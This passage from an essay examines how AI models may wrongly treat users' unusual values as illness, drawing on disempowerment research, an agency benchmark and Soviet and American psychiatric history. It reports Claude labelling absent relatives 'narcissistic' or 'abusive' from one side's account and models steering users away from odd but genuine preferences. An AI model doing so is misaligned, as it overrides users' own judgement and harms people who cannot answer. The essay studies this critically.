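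A reply that voiced concerns explicitly, as Anthropic instructs, could fail these criteria. The criteria also treat questioning a delusion at all as a fault, which is hard to reconcile with honesty when a user asks outright whether the neighbours are poisoning her water. Still, an assistant can say that it has no evidence of poison, ask how she is sleeping and suggest someone she could talk to. It can do all of this without deciding whether she is psychotic, so it does much less harm if its suspicion is wrong.

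### Whose values the assistant follows

Sharma and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, looked for more than delusions. They call someone disempowered in a situation if their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentic to their values, or their actions don't fit those values. They mostly rated whether a conversation could cause this, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next.

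The most common serious problem was severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. About one in 300 conversations, or around 5,000 in the sample, showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The problems were concentrated in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, for unclear reasons. Users also rated these conversations more favourably than average, so training on such ratings alone might make the problem worse.

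Their distinction between correcting someone and distorting their values does not depend on which values are right. In one of their examples, a person must decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. If she thinks the land is scrub and an assistant shows her that endangered species live there, it has corrected a factual mistake. If it pressures her into putting economic needs before the forest, or the forest before economic needs, it has distorted her judgement. By this standard, even a morally correct assistant can do wrong by replacing her values with its own.

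That rule would have protected the people whom Cartwright and Snezhnevsky labelled ill. It is less attractive when the user's own values are cruel, since an assistant that shames a bully into kindness might count as disempowering him. The study also measured this kind of distortion by looking for users who handed their moral judgements to Claude. This measure could miss a user whom an assistant slowly embarrasses out of her religion, because she may never ask it for a verdict.

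Sharma and colleagues found that Claude also judged people who weren't in the conversation. It called partners and relatives "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive" and told users what to do about the relationship. Some of those people may have deserved the label, but Claude had heard only one side, and the people it labelled had no chance to object.

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested more directly whether assistants respect unusual values. A simulated user states a very unconventional value, such as caring about palindromes, and must choose between it and something conventional, such as money. The user might prefer a worse-paid job because the employer's name reads the same backwards. The assistant does well if it accepts the value and helps accordingly, and badly if it steers the user towards the money.

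Anthropic's models supported users' agency the most overall across the benchmark's six behaviours, but the least on this one. That fits the worry that training can make an assistant considerate in general but reluctant to believe that someone really wants something odd. The evidence is limited, however. Sturgeon and colleagues deliberately chose arbitrary values to avoid triggering the models' safety rules, so their results may not carry over to religion or politics. A friend might also reasonably ask a person whether the palindrome is worth the lower salary. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against treating the scores as a ranking, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested.

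### Joining a religion and leaving one

A better test would use values that people argue about and change only the direction of the decision. Suppose Ruth tells an assistant that she is leaving her teaching job to enter the order, seven months after her husband's death. A matched user, Agnes, a 52-year-old nun, says she is leaving the same order to teach chemistry, seven months after the death of her closest friend there. Both have slept normally, give the same number of reasons and say a trusted person helped them think. The researcher would write hundreds of these pairs, covering several religions, and record how often the assistant mentions grief, suggests counselling or recommends delay.

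Suppose the assistant suggests counselling to 30% of the people joining and 10% of those leaving. That 20-point gap would need an explanation, because with 400 conversations of each kind, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about six percentage points. Each user should then reply that grief isn't the reason. If the assistant drops the suggestion for Agnes but presses Ruth harder, it is treating only Ruth's protest as a symptom.

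A gap between how an assistant treats joining a group and leaving one wouldn't prove prejudice by itself, because the two decisions can carry different risks. Some groups make it very hard to leave, and people who do leave may lose their home and family. An assistant could also pass the test by suspecting everyone equally, so the test needs a third kind of user who shows real signs of illness, such as a woman who believes the prioress sends her orders through the radio. A good assistant would respond to those signs in the same way whether she was joining or leaving.

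Neither Sturgeon and colleagues' benchmark nor Aquilina and colleagues' simulations make this comparison. The benchmark compares odd values with conventional ones, and the simulations compare users with and without delusions. But Aquilina and colleagues generated 4,200 conversations with simulated users, so a company could run the religious version cheaply.

### Criteria, appeals and second thoughts

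Stating the criteria for suspecting illness helps because other people can then criticize them. Cartwright published his reasoning, which allowed a northern editor to ridicule it. But the published criteria for sluggish schizophrenia were vague enough to fit almost anyone. A useful criterion must be able to show that someone isn't ill, and it mustn't include the disputed value. Spitzer's test met both conditions. In Ruth's case, an assistant could properly consider whether she has stopped sleeping or believes things that the evidence plainly contradicts, but not whether she wants to obey a prioress.

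Yudkowsky suggests an exercise that would help with writing such criteria. He imagines terrorists who are building a superintelligence and want to avoid a terrible mistake, asks what advice he would give them, and then follows that advice himself. A company could ask whether it would accept its own instructions if they came from a developer whose religion or politics it despised. For example, "Watch for detachment from reality" sounds harmless, but a developer might think that atheism, or belief in God, is a form of detachment.

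An appeal works only if the second judge is independent. Plyushch faced a second commission, but it came from the health ministry and Snezhnevsky himself sat on it. If Ruth could appeal only to another model from the same company, that model might well have the same bias about what is normal for a widow. Human reviewers can share a prejudice too, as most American psychiatrists would have about gay people in 1965. Their profession changed partly because psychiatrists heard from gay people who were well. Ruth's case should therefore go to someone who knows convent life, perhaps a former nun, as well as to a doctor.

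An assistant should also make its suspicions easy to undo. In the Soviet Union, a diagnosis could keep someone in hospital indefinitely. For an assistant, the equivalent is a note in its memory that a user may be unstable. Such a note should expire within days unless there is new evidence, and the user should be able to read and dispute it. Letting the user delete it immediately is riskier, because someone in a manic episode would probably do so. A short expiry date limits how long a mistaken note can do harm, even if the user can't delete it.
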